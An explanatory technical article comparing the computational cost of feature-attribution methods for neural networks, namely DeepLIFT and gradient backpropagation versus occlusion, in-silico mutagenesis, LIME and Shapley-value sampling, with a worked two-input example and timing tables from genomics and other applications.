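# DeepLIFT and the Cost of Explaining a Neural Network: One Backward Pass or Many Perturbations

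## What a feature attribution is and how it is computed

A feature attribution is a set of scores, one for each input of a neural network, that divides the credit or blame for a single prediction among those inputs. If a network labels a photograph "dog", every pixel gets a score. If a network predicts whether a protein will bind to a stretch of DNA, the inputs are the letters of the sequence, and a biologist may care more about which letters drove the prediction than about the prediction itself. Dozens of methods compute such scores. Some change the inputs and run the network again, often thousands of times. Others send a signal from the output back to the inputs, and DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures), which dates from 2016 and 2017, does this in a single backward pass.

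### The network, forwards and backwards

A basic neural network is a stack of layers, each made up of units. A unit multiplies the numbers from the layer below by fixed weights, adds the results together with a constant called the bias, and puts the sum through a nonlinearity, which is a fixed function of one number. The result is the unit's activation. The most common nonlinearity is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. An older one, the sigmoid $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, maps any number into the range between 0 and 1, and is steep around zero and almost flat far from it. Nearly all the difficulty of attribution comes from the nonlinearities. Without them, the network would reduce to one large weighted sum, and each input's contribution would be its overall weight times the amount by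 which it changed.

A forward pass is one run of this arithmetic from input to output. In a network that classifies, the last step usually turns weighted sums into probabilities, with a sigmoid for a yes-or-no question or a softmax for more than two classes. The weighted sum going into that step is the logit, and most attribution methods explain the logit rather than the probability. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), which defines DeepLIFT in its present form, gives a reason. Suppose the logit is $x_1 + x_2$ and both inputs are 0 in the neutral case, so the probability starts at 0.5. If $x_1$ is 50 and $x_2$ stays at 0, the probability rises to almost exactly 1, and $x_1$ gets a score of 0.5 for the whole rise. If both inputs are 100, the probability is still almost exactly 1, so the inputs split the same rise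 and each gets 0.25, which halves the score of $x_1$ even though its value has doubled. Scores for the logit avoid this problem because $x_1$ gets 50 in the first case and 100 in the second.

The gradient of the logit with respect to an input is the rate at which the logit changes when that input alone changes by a tiny amount. A gradient of 4 means that raising the input by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.04. Gradients can be estimated by nudging the inputs one at a time, but the chain rule gives all of them together, because every operation in the network has a simple derivative. The derivative of a weighted sum with respect to one of its inputs is that input's weight, and the derivative of a ReLU is 1 if its input was positive and 0 if it was negative. A backward pass starts at the logit with the number 1 and goes through the operations in reverse, multiplying by each derivative and adding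 the results wherever one unit feeds several others. The numbers it produces at the inputs are the gradients. Training uses the same procedure, called backpropagation, to work out how to adjust the weights. The procedure needs both the weights and the activations from the forward pass, since the derivative of each ReLU depends on its input.

### The score and the reference

A gradient describes the network in the immediate neighbourhood of one input. An attribution usually has to account for something larger: why the output is this high, compared with what it would have been otherwise. "Otherwise" needs a definite value, and the reference supplies it. The reference is a neutral input, chosen by the user, against which the method explains the prediction. Write $f$ for the logit, $x$ for the actual input, $x'$ for the reference and $\phi_i$ for the score of input $i$. Most methods then aim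 for

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

The scores add up to the difference between the output on the actual input and the output on the reference. The DeepLIFT papers call this property summation-to-delta, but elsewhere it is usually called completeness. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, consider it the closest thing the field has to a common goal, though plain gradients don't satisfy it. A positive score means that the input raised the output relative to its reference value, and a negative score means that it lowered the output, so only a score near zero means that an input is unimportant.

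The equation fixes the total but not how it is divided among the inputs, which depends on the reference. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1), where the output is 1. With (0, 0) as the reference, changing either input alone leaves the output at 0, and two of the standard methods give each input one half. With (1, 0) as the reference, the first input already has its actual value, so the second gets the whole 1. The function and the prediction are the same in both cases, and both attributions are valid because they explain the change in output from different references.

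The choice of reference depends on the kind of data. For images of handwritten digits on a black background, Shrikumar and colleagues used an input of all zeros, which matches the background. For DNA, they either used the frequencies of the four letters in background sequence or averaged the results over several references made by shuffling the letters of the sequence being explained. According to the notes for Kundaje Lab's *DeepLIFT*, the original software, a reference should as a rule of thumb keep the properties one does not care about and scramble the ones one does. In the notes' example of small colour photographs, using a blurred copy of the picture as the reference made the outlines of objects stand out in the scores, while a black reference gave a more confusing picture, possibly because the network was also using colour. Finding the best reference is an open problem, according to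 the same notes.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) distinguishes feature attribution from data attribution, which looks for the training examples that influenced a prediction. Feature attribution scores also need further assumptions before they can support causal claims about the world. A high score for a letter of DNA is evidence about the network, but it doesn't by itself show that the letter matters in a living cell. Sarpong and Commey consider confusing these two kinds of claim a major source of misreading where the stakes are high.

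### Two families of methods

Perturbation methods change the inputs, run the network again and score the change in output. For images, one can slide a patch across the picture and record how the prediction changes at each position. The equivalent for DNA is in-silico mutagenesis, which swaps letters one position at a time and records how the output changes. LIME, a method from 2016, makes many altered copies of an input and fits a small linear model to the network's outputs on them, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. These methods are model-agnostic because they need only the network's inputs and outputs, but they require a new forward pass for every altered input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argue for this approach in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* because the explanation can use words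 even if the model runs on long vectors of numbers, and it keeps the same form when someone replaces the model. They explained the sentence "This is not bad." for two different sentiment classifiers, a simple regression on single words and a recurrent neural network, and could compare the two lists of word scores side by side.

Backpropagation methods leave the input unchanged and work backwards from the output, using the weights and activations. The simplest uses the gradients themselves as scores. Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the value of its input. Integrated Gradients averages gradients at points along the straight line from the reference to the actual input, so it needs several backward passes. DeepLIFT needs only one, and replaces each derivative with a ratio of finite differences between the actual input and the reference. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine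 Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes backpropagation methods, which use internal information about the model, from perturbation methods, which use only its inputs and outputs. Sarpong and Commey's taxonomy likewise lists gradient and backpropagation methods as specific to differentiable models.

DeepLIFT is therefore not model-agnostic, and it needs more than an ordinary gradient does. It requires the activation of every unit on both the actual input and the reference, and a rule for each kind of operation between input and output. The Kundaje Lab code cannot treat a model as a black box to query. It converts a saved model from the Keras library into a stack of DeepLIFT's own layers, so somebody who trained a network with other tools first has to rebuild it from those layers or convert it to the Keras format. Later implementations instead override the gradient operations of a general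 deep-learning library, which covers more architectures, but they still have to intercept each operation as it runs. Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, has separate code for operations such as a directly called exponential, because its usual method of interception misses them. DeepLIFT cannot explain a random forest, or a commercial model offered only as a service with its weights kept private, whereas LIME could be applied to either.

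### Where DeepLIFT came from

Avanti Shrikumar, Peyton Greenside, Anna Shcherbina and Anshul Kundaje, all at Stanford, described the first version of DeepLIFT in a 2016 preprint, *Not Just A Black Box*. That version already used a reference and a backward pass over finite differences. They tested it on a network that sorted small photographs into 200 classes and on one that detected whether two patterns, GATA and CAGATG, occurred together in artificial DNA sequences of 200 letters. The preprint's abstract now refers readers to a newer version, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in August 2017. The newer version added the RevealCancel rule, an optional way of treating positive and negative contributions separately. Its experiments used handwritten digits instead of photographs and kept the artificial DNA. Because both versions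 have the same name, a result labelled "DeepLIFT" may or may not involve RevealCancel.

DeepLIFT has been connected with genomics from the start, and its original software has a setting called "GenomicsDefault". tangermeme's *Tutorial A3 Deep LIFT SHAP*, part of a toolkit for DNA models, presents a version of the method that averages over several references, and notes that suitable reference sequences are fairly easy to generate in genomics. Shuffling a sequence keeps its letters but breaks up its patterns, whereas it is hard to think of an equally natural neutral reference for a photograph.

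### A small network to work with

The differences between the methods are easiest to follow in a network small enough to compute by hand. Take one with two inputs, two hidden units and one output, which plays the part of the logit:

$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2 - 1, \qquad z_2 = -x_1 + x_2 + 2,$$

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2), \qquad y = 3h_1 + h_2.$$

The actual input is (2, 1) and the reference is (0, 0). A forward pass on the actual input gives $z_1 = 2 + 1 - 1 = 2$ and $z_2 = -2 + 1 + 2 = 1$. Both are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged, and $y = 3 \cdot 2 + 1 = 7$. On the reference, only the biases remain, so $z_1 = -1$ and $z_2 = 2$. The ReLU turns the $-1$ into 0 and leaves the 2 unchanged, so $y = 3 \cdot 0 + 2 = 2$.

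| | Actual input | Reference | Difference-from-reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $z_1$ | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| $z_2$ | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| $h_1$ | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| $h_2$ | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| $y$ | 7 | 2 | 5 |

The last column gives each quantity's difference-from-reference, which is its value on the actual input minus its value on the reference. DeepLIFT marks this difference with a delta, so $\Delta y = 5$. An attribution that satisfies summation-to-delta must divide this 5 between $x_1$ and $x_2$, but any two numbers that add up to 5 meet that requirement. Two features of the network make the choice difficult. First, the change in $x_1$ raises $z_1$ and lowers $z_2$, so it pushes the output up along one path and down along the other. Second, the two inputs together raise $z_1$ by 3, but $h_1$ rises by only 2, because the first unit of the increase brings $z_1$ from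 $-1$ to zero, where the ReLU still outputs zero. The attribution method therefore has to determine how much of the 5 to assign to each input, and which input's share to reduce for the lost unit.

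## Why perturbation methods need many forward passes

The simplest way to score the two inputs of the small network is to set each in turn to its reference value of 0 and measure how far the output falls. With $x_1$ at 0 and $x_2$ still at 1, $h_1$ is 0 and $h_2$ is 3, so the output falls from 7 to 3 and $x_1$ scores 4. With $x_2$ at 0 and $x_1$ still at 2, $h_1$ is 1 and $h_2$ is 0, so the output is again 3 and $x_2$ also scores 4.

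The two scores add up to 8, although the output rose by only 5 from the reference. To see where the extra 3 comes from, let $s_1$ be 1 when $x_1$ has its actual value and 0 when it has its reference value, and define $s_2$ in the same way. There are four combinations, with outputs 2, 3, 3 and 7, and one formula reproduces them all:

$$v(s_1, s_2) = 2 + s_1 + s_2 + 3 s_1 s_2.$$

Each input adds 1 by itself, and the two together add another 3. Removing either input also removes that 3, so each input gets credit for all of it.

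### Counting the runs

This procedure is called occlusion. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, call the version that sets one input at a time to zero Occlusion-1. It takes one forward pass on the original input and one more for every input removed. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, so scoring each one takes 50,176 further passes. Covering one 16 by 16 patch at a time with grey reduces this to 196, but then all 256 pixels in a patch share one score. The patch size also affects the result. Ancona and colleagues show an example in which the scores concentrate on the main subject of the picture only when the patches are large. They add that perturbation methods can take hours for a single image.

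DNA has no blank letter to substitute, so in-silico mutagenesis tries the three other letters at each position, which takes $3L$ forward passes for a sequence of length $L$. *Predicting gene expression using millions of yeast promoters reveals cis-regulatory logic* mutated 80 positions in each promoter (the stretch of DNA where the reading of a gene begins), so each promoter needed 240 passes. The 500-letter sequences in *Cell-type-directed design of synthetic enhancers* needed 1,500 each. Proteins need more passes per position because each amino acid has 19 alternatives.

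The three changes in output at a position still have to be turned into a score. The yeast researchers averaged them and reversed the sign, so that a letter scores highly if replacing it lowers the predicted expression. *Basset*, which introduced a network of that name that predicts which stretches of DNA are accessible in a cell, keeps the largest decrease and the largest increase that any mutation causes at each position.

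Shapley values take far more computation. They come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. To compute them, we start from the reference and switch the inputs to their actual values one at a time, in some order, recording how much the output changes at each step. An input's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. The running example has two orders. If $x_1$ goes first, it raises the output from 2 to 3, a change of 1. If it goes second, it raises the output from 3 to 7, a change of 4. Its Shapley value is therefore 2.5, and so is that of $x_2$ by the same arithmetic. The two values add up to 5, as summation-to-delta requires, because the shared 3 is now split in half.

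For $N$ inputs, let $v(S)$ be the output when the inputs in the set $S$ have their actual values and the others are absent. Then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before input $i$. The sum runs over every set that leaves out $i$, so computing all the scores requires running the network on all $2^N$ subsets. That is 1,024 runs for 10 inputs, just over a million for 20, and about $10^{59}$ for the 196 patches of the photograph.

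In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) argue for Shapley values by showing that, among scores that add up in this way, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The scores must account for the whole output, an absent input must score zero, and an input's score must not fall when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination with other inputs. They call these scores SHAP values, for Shapley additive explanations.

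| Method | Runs on altered inputs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion by pixel | one per pixel | 50,176 for a 224 by 224 image |
| Occlusion by patch | one per patch | 196 for patches of 16 by 16 |
| In-silico mutagenesis of DNA | three per position | 3,000 for 1,000 letters |
| Exact Shapley values | $2^N$ subsets, including the original and the reference | 1,024 for 10 inputs |
| LIME and KernelSHAP | as many as the user chooses | 50,000 for one handwritten digit |

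### Sampling subsets and fitting a linear model

One can estimate Shapley values by adding features in random orders and averaging how much each feature changes the output. LIME and KernelSHAP instead sample subsets of features and estimate all the scores at once with a regression.

LIME first groups the raw inputs into pieces that a person can recognise, such as words or superpixels, which are small regions of an image. It then switches random subsets of the pieces off. For an image, Lundberg and Lee describe filling an absent superpixel with the average of its neighbouring pixels. The linear model that it fits to the network's outputs has the form

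$$g(s) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i s_i$$

LIME fits this model by minimising the sum of its squared errors, each weighted by $\pi(s)$ for that altered copy, plus a penalty for complexity.

The weights matter a great deal, even in the running example. If all four combinations count equally and there is no penalty, the best linear model gives 2.5 to each input. If the copy with both inputs absent counts for nothing, the line fits the other three outputs exactly and the scores are 4 and 4, the same as for occlusion. A weighting that falls off gradually with distance gives something in between. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME chooses its weights heuristically, so that its scores need not account for the whole output. They worked out which weights make the regression return Shapley values:

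$$\pi(s) = \frac{N-1}{\binom{N}{|s|}\,|s|\,(N-|s|)},$$

where $|s|$ is the number of inputs present. KernelSHAP is the regression with these weights and no penalty. With 10 inputs, a subset containing a single input has 70 times the weight of a subset containing five. The weight is infinite for the full set and for the empty set, which forces the linear model to match the network exactly on the original and on the reference. In the running example it must therefore start at 2 and reach 7, leaving 5 to divide. The two remaining outputs are equal, so the fit gives 2.5 to each input. It predicts 4.5 when only one input is present, where the network's output is 3. The regression can thus return exact Shapley values while describing the network rather badly in between.

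Each run helps to determine all the coefficients, so the sampling is efficient. Lundberg and Lee compared KernelSHAP, direct sampling of Shapley values, and LIME on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its inputs and one that used 3 of its 100. They repeated each estimate 200 times at every sample size. KernelSHAP needed fewer runs than direct sampling to reach the same accuracy. LIME's values could differ substantially from the Shapley values.

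The number of samples needed depends on how much the estimate varies between repetitions. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) separates this variance from bias, a consistent error in one direction that more repetitions would not remove, and finds in a test on census data that nearly all the error is variance. The variance falls in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ samples, a rate that the paper proves for an unbiased variant of KernelSHAP and assumes for the original. The typical error therefore falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many runs, and one more correct decimal place takes a hundred times as many. Drawing each subset together with its complement, the inputs it leaves out, lowers the variance for the same number of runs. *SIM-Shapley* (2025) refines the estimate over successive rounds and proves that the variance shrinks geometrically, which gives the user a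 rule for when to stop.

Lundberg and Lee ran both KernelSHAP and LIME with 50,000 samples in their test on handwritten digits. The number of forward passes can exceed the number of subsets, because a common way to represent an absent input is to fill it in from many examples in the data and average the outputs. With 100 examples for each of 2,000 subsets, this would take 200,000 forward passes.

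### What the runs buy

Schreiber, Nair and colleagues (2021) point out in *Accelerating in-silico saturation mutagenesis using compressed sensing* that perturbation methods are model-agnostic, so the model doesn't have to be differentiable.

Occlusion and mutagenesis scores are also easy to interpret, because each is the difference between two outputs that the network actually produced. Ancona and colleagues contrast this with backpropagation methods, whose scores are hard to relate directly to any change in the output. A geneticist who wants to know what the network predicts when an A becomes a C at position 500 can run it on the mutated sequence. For this reason, Nair, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2020), in *fastISM*, call mutagenesis the method of choice for genetic variants, and they note that researchers use it as a benchmark for other attribution methods. Researchers also don't have to choose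 a neutral reference sequence to use it. Shapley values are less direct, because they average over many such differences. In the running example, switching on $x_1$ raises the output by either 1 or 4, so its score of 2.5 is not the effect of any single change.

Forward passes are also efficient when a network has many outputs, because a single pass shows a mutation's effect on all of them. BPNet predicts a protein's binding at each position along a stretch of DNA. On a version with 1,001 outputs, Nair and colleagues needed 46 seconds for ordinary mutagenesis of 100 sequences, while a relative of DeepLIFT, which must repeat its backward pass for each output, took 1,743 seconds.

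### Redundant inputs

The measured effect of a perturbation can still mislead about which inputs the network relies on. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a network whose output is $i_1 + i_2$, capped at 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 leaves the output at 1, because the other is enough. Occlusion therefore gives both inputs a score of zero and accounts for none of the output. The same would happen with a DNA model that responds fully to one copy of a binding site, if the sequence contained two.

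Shapley values handle this case. Whichever input comes first in the order raises the output by 1 and the other adds nothing, so each scores one half on average. Shapley values also help when inputs work against each other. In a user study, Lundberg and Lee described a sickness score of 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. For the patient with both, removing either symptom raises the score from 2 to 5, so occlusion gives each symptom −3, even though together they raise the score from 0 to 2. Each symptom's Shapley value is 1, the average of the 5 it adds when it comes first and the −3 it adds when it comes second. Participants divided the credit in a way that agreed much better with Shapley values than with the other methods in the study.

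One could instead remove several inputs at once, but the number of combinations grows quickly. The photograph's 196 patches form 19,110 pairs and more than 1.2 million groups of three. A DNA sequence of 1,000 letters has about 4.5 million double mutants. Removing inputs one at a time is feasible largely because it ignores these combinations.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Critics of perturbation object that the altered inputs may be unlike anything the network saw in training. If a grey square covers the middle of a photograph and the output falls, the cause could be the missing information or the square itself. Subset methods are more vulnerable to this problem than single removals, because a typical random subset switches off about half of the picture.

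Absent inputs can be filled in with realistic values, but it is hard to decide what those values should depend on. Suppose two inputs are always equal in the data, both 0 or both 1 with equal chance, and the model returns the first. The actual input is (1, 1). Filling in an absent input without regard to the other gives the first input a Shapley value of 0.5 and the second 0, which matches how the model works. But the calculation runs the model on (0, 1), an input that never occurs. Filling in only values that fit with the input still present avoids such impossible inputs, because knowing either input reveals the other. Each input then gets a Shapley value of 0.25, so the second gets credit although the model ignores it.

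Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, take the second course by default. They train a separate network, the surrogate, to reproduce the original model's predictions from inputs with random parts masked, so the network that processes masked inputs has been trained on them. If training succeeds perfectly, the surrogate returns the original model's average prediction given the inputs still visible. The resulting scores reflect the information in each input rather than the model's algebraic dependence on it. They suit someone who wants to know which measurements are informative, but are less useful to an engineer checking a suspicion that the model uses a particular column, since both columns in the example above would get the same score. Unlike simply querying a finished model, this method also requires training data and training time.

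The objection is weakest in genomics. Changing one letter in a sequence still leaves a sequence of ordinary letters, and such variants occur in nature. Users are often asking about the altered sequence itself.

### Reducing the number and the price of runs

The easiest way to reduce the number of forward passes is to group input features, as with the 196 patches. For text, one can score sentences instead of words. Batching processes many altered inputs at once on a graphics processor, which shortens the wait up to a point but doesn't reduce the number of inputs. When Schreiber and colleagues timed ordinary mutagenesis on six DNA networks, larger batches stopped helping beyond a certain size.

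Perturbation methods can also save computation by reusing activations from the original sequence. Most DNA networks begin with convolutional layers, in which each unit sees only a short window of the layer below, so a mutation changes few activations in the early layers. Nair and colleagues built fastISM, which stores the activations for the original sequence and recomputes only those the mutation can affect. In a Basset-like network with windows of 19 letters in the first layer, a mutation at position 500 affects 19 of the 1,000 positions there. It affects a larger share of each later layer, and the final fully connected layers must be recomputed in full. Even so, one mutant takes 15.5 million operations instead of about 271 million, a theoretical reduction of about 17 times.

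The measured savings depend on the architecture. These are Nair and colleagues' times in seconds for 100 sequences:

| Network | Sequence length | Ordinary mutagenesis | fastISM | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basset | 1,000 | 27.4 | 2.7 | 10 times |
| Basset | 2,000 | 100.4 | 6.5 | 15 times |
| Factorized Basset | 1,000 | 69.0 | 5.5 | 13 times |
| Factorized Basset | 2,000 | 262.2 | 18.0 | 15 times |
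| BPNet | 1,000 | 46.1 | 29.0 | 1.6 times |
| BPNet | 2,000 | 174.0 | 81.5 | 2.1 times |

Doubling the sequence length nearly quadruples the time for ordinary mutagenesis, because there are twice as many mutants and each is twice as long. fastISM saves time by reusing the values that a mutation doesn't change, but it gains little on BPNet. The windows in BPNet's later layers have wide gaps, so a single mutation soon affects a large part of the sequence and leaves little to reuse.

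Schreiber and colleagues' Yuzu goes further by running fewer sequences through each convolution. It uses compressed sensing, which resembles pooled medical testing, where a laboratory tests mixtures of several people's samples and works out the individual results. Yuzu takes the difference between each mutant and the original, which is zero almost everywhere, and adds these differences together in random combinations. Because a convolution is linear, its output for a combination is the same combination of the individual outputs, so Yuzu can solve for the individual outputs. A ReLU is not linear, so Yuzu adds the original activations back, applies the ReLU and subtracts the original's output. The number of combinations depends on how far a mutation's effect reaches and stays constant as the sequence gets longer.

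On single convolutions with different numbers of filters, Yuzu was up to 116 times faster than ordinary mutagenesis in the worst case and up to 247 times faster in the best. The speed-up shrank as windows got wider, from 1,487 times for a window of one letter to 95 times for 21. Whole networks also contain other operations, and the speed-up on several common architectures was around ten times or somewhat more. With one sequence at a time, Yuzu was still faster than ordinary mutagenesis, while fastISM is usually slower because of its bookkeeping. At the largest batch sizes, fastISM caught up with Yuzu on Basset and BPNet. These timings exclude Yuzu's one-time preparation step for each network. According to the software notes reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *yuzu*, this step takes about as long as ordinary mutagenesis of one sequence, and the method works only on networks of modest size, well short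 of large genomic models such as Enformer. Both tools compute the same scores as ordinary mutagenesis, apart from tiny numerical differences.

FastSHAP instead saves time by training a network to produce the explanations. Jethani and colleagues train this explainer to minimize KernelSHAP's regression error, averaged over many examples and random subsets of their features, because computing Shapley values for many examples to train on would take too much computation. The error is smallest when the explainer's outputs are the Shapley values. A final correction spreads any shortfall in the total evenly over the features. Explaining a new example then takes one forward pass of the explainer. To match its accuracy on three tables of data with 12, 60 and 96 columns, KernelSHAP needed between 1,200 and 2,000 model evaluations for each prediction.

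The comparison leaves out the computation needed for training. Jethani and colleagues used 32 to 64 subsets for each training example in these experiments. With 10,000 examples and 32 subsets, one sweep through the data takes 320,000 evaluations, about as many as KernelSHAP would need for 160 to 270 explanations, and training takes many sweeps. The method is worthwhile for explaining a stream of predictions from a fixed model, but direct sampling takes less computation for a handful of predictions or a model that changes every week.

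Large language models have hundreds of inputs, each run takes a lot of computation, and the meaning of a word often depends on other words. Plain LIME and KernelSHAP give each word one number, so they cannot show that "not" and "bad" matter as a pair. SPEX, a 2025 method, searches for such interactions, which correspond to the term $3s_1s_2$ in the running example. It avoids trying every combination by relying on sparsity, the finding that a few interactions account for most of the output. It can handle about 1,000 inputs, but finding interactions among up to five of 100 inputs still takes about 20,000 runs.

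*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts the number of forward passes to about a tenth by using a second regularity. When a group of inputs mattered, the smaller groups formed by leaving out one member also mattered in more than 80% of cases, based on 20 examples each from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. Boosted decision trees are good at learning this structure because they build up a combination one input at a time. ProxySPEX masks random subsets of the inputs, runs the language model on each and trains the trees to predict its outputs. It then extracts the interactions from the trees, which takes little computation. About 200 terms were enough to keep the trees' accuracy.

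Butler and colleagues tested how well ProxySPEX predicted the model's output on 1,000 new masked versions of each input. It did roughly 15% to 25% better than a linear model with one coefficient per part of the input, which stopped improving as the number of runs grew. At equal accuracy, ProxySPEX was about three times faster than SPEX on a small language model and five times faster on a model of images and captions, though it reduced the number of runs by more than that. It still needs many runs. The experiments used between 2 and 8 times $n \log_2 n$ masked versions for an input of $n$ parts, or 9,216 to 36,864 forward passes for a 512-word film review.

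## How one backward pass scores every input, and what it costs

Perturbation methods work by querying a network. Someone who also has the weights can score every input with one forward pass and one backward pass, because the forward pass produces nearly all the values needed to compute the derivatives.

### The backward pass on the small network

Backpropagation is reverse-mode differentiation applied to neural networks. In the running example, the forward pass on (2, 1) gave $z_1 = 2$, $z_2 = 1$ and $y = 7$. The backward pass computes the derivative of $y$ with respect to each quantity, working from the output back to the inputs.

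| Quantity | Calculation | Derivative of $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| $y$ | starting value | 1 |
| $h_1$ | weight 3 × 1 | 3 |
| $h_2$ | weight 1 × 1 | 1 |
| $z_1$ | ReLU slope 1 × 3 | 3 |
| $z_2$ | ReLU slope 1 × 1 | 1 |
| $x_1$ | 1 × 3 + (−1) × 1 | 2 |
| $x_2$ | 1 × 3 + 1 × 1 | 4 |

Both ReLU slopes are 1 because $z_1$ and $z_2$ are positive. If $z_1$ had been negative, its slope would have been 0 and nothing would have passed back through $h_1$. The last two rows contain additions because each input feeds both hidden units. A small rise in $x_1$ raises the output at a rate of 3 through $h_1$ and lowers it at a rate of 1 through $h_2$, so the net rate is 2. Raising $x_1$ to 2.01 confirms this, since $z_1$ becomes 2.01, $z_2$ becomes 0.99, and the output becomes 7.02.

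A gradient is a rate, so it leaves out how large the input is. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model, $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, that predicts someone's capital in ten years from two investments. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar would earn far more in the second investment. But if the investor has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first accounts for 105,000 dollars of the final capital and the second for 10,000. Gradient times input gives these two amounts.

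In the running example, gradient times input gives $2 \cdot 2 = 4$ for $x_1$ and $4 \cdot 1 = 4$ for $x_2$. The scores add up to 8, although the output is 7. The difference comes from the biases. As long as both ReLUs receive positive numbers, the network computes

$$y = 3(x_1 + x_2 - 1) + (-x_1 + x_2 + 2) = 2x_1 + 4x_2 - 1.$$

The biases of −1 and 2 contribute $3 \cdot (-1) + 1 \cdot 2 = -1$ to the output, and no input gets a score for that part. In any network made only of weighted sums and ReLUs, the scores and the bias contributions add up exactly to the output. Other operations can widen the gap between the summed scores and the output. Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, computed gradient times input for VMamba-T, an image classifier that also multiplies activations together and rescales them. For the median image, the sum of the scores differed from the logit by 82% of the logit's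 value.

The scores of 4 and 4 match the occlusion scores only because of the chosen input. Occlusion ran the network on (0, 1) and (2, 0). At each of those points, one of the ReLUs has just reached zero, so the linear formula still gives the right output. At the reference (0, 0), the formula gives −1 but the network gives 2. Because of that gap of 3, gradient times input assigns a total of 8 when the output rose by only 5.

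### Why more inputs cost so little

Forward-mode differentiation applies the chain rule in the other direction. It gives one input a rate of change of 1 and carries the rates up through the network. For $x_1$, $z_1$ rises at a rate of 1 and $z_2$ falls at a rate of 1, so $y$ changes at a rate of $3 - 1 = 2$. Getting the gradient for $x_2$ requires another sweep from the bottom. With a thousand inputs, forward mode needs a thousand sweeps, just as nudging the inputs one at a time would.

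The backward pass computes the 3 and the 1 at the hidden units once and uses them for both inputs. A third input would add two multiplications, one for each hidden unit, to both the backward pass and the forward pass. So both passes get longer at about the same rate as inputs are added, and the ratio between their lengths stays roughly constant.

The backward pass saves much more computation in a deep network. A gradient can be calculated by multiplying the derivatives along each path from an input to the output, then adding the products. The running example has two paths from each input. A fully connected network with 10 hidden layers of 100 units has $100^{10} = 10^{20}$ paths from any one input, but only about 90,000 connections between its hidden layers. The backward pass uses each connection once, because the number at a unit already includes every path from that unit to the output.

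The values that a backward pass computes at the hidden units can also be useful. *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* (Griewank, 2012) recounts that Seppo Linnainmaa thought of the reverse mode in a Copenhagen park in 1970, when he wanted to know how rounding errors inside a long calculation affect its result. Multiplying each intermediate value's derivative by its rounding error gives that error's approximate share of the final error. This is an attribution to rounding errors instead of inputs. Several people in other fields found the same method independently, including Griewank in 1987, after a colleague challenged him to find a function whose gradient could not be computed with about as much computation as the function itself.

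### The cheap gradient principle

Griewank calls it the "cheap gradient principle" that computing the gradient of a function with a single output takes at most a fixed multiple of the computation needed for the function itself, however many inputs there are. He quotes the optimisation researcher Phil Wolfe, who complained in 1982 of a common misconception that computing a function of $n$ variables together with its gradient takes about $n + 1$ times as much computation as the function alone. Wolfe put the usual ratio at 1.5.

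Baur and Strassen (1983), in *The Complexity of Partial Derivatives*, studied functions built from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They proved that computing such a function and all its partial derivatives together takes at most 4 times as many operations as computing the function alone. The factor is at most 3 if only multiplications and divisions between computed quantities count.

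The 3 comes from counting multiplications. Suppose the forward pass multiplies $u$ by $v$, and the backward pass reaches the product with the number $s$. The derivative with respect to $u$ is $s \cdot v$, and the derivative with respect to $v$ is $s \cdot u$. The forward pass does one multiplication and the backward pass does two, for a total of three, regardless of the number of inputs.

Baur and Strassen also count multiplications by constants separately, and the factor for these is only 2. This case matters most for attribution because a trained network's weights are constants, so a layer of weighted sums consists entirely of additions and multiplications by constants. Going back through such a layer therefore takes about as much arithmetic as going forward through it.

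Other sources give different constants. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) states the theorem with a factor of 5, measured in arithmetic circuit size, and *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) says a full gradient often takes about 4 to 5 times as much computation as the function. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a survey, takes its figures from Griewank and Walther's 2008 textbook, where the constant is always below 6 and typically between 2 and 3. The constant depends on which operations one counts and on the computer, so some variation is expected.

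The same survey timed three ways of computing a gradient on a formula from thermodynamics. These are its times as multiples of one evaluation of the formula:

| Number of variables | Numerical differences | Forward mode | Reverse mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 6.9 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| 22 | 17.2 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| 50 | 28.6 | 7.7 | 2.0 |

With one variable, reverse mode is the slowest of the three. From 8 variables to 50, its running time relative to the formula's hardly changes, while the relative times of the other two keep rising.

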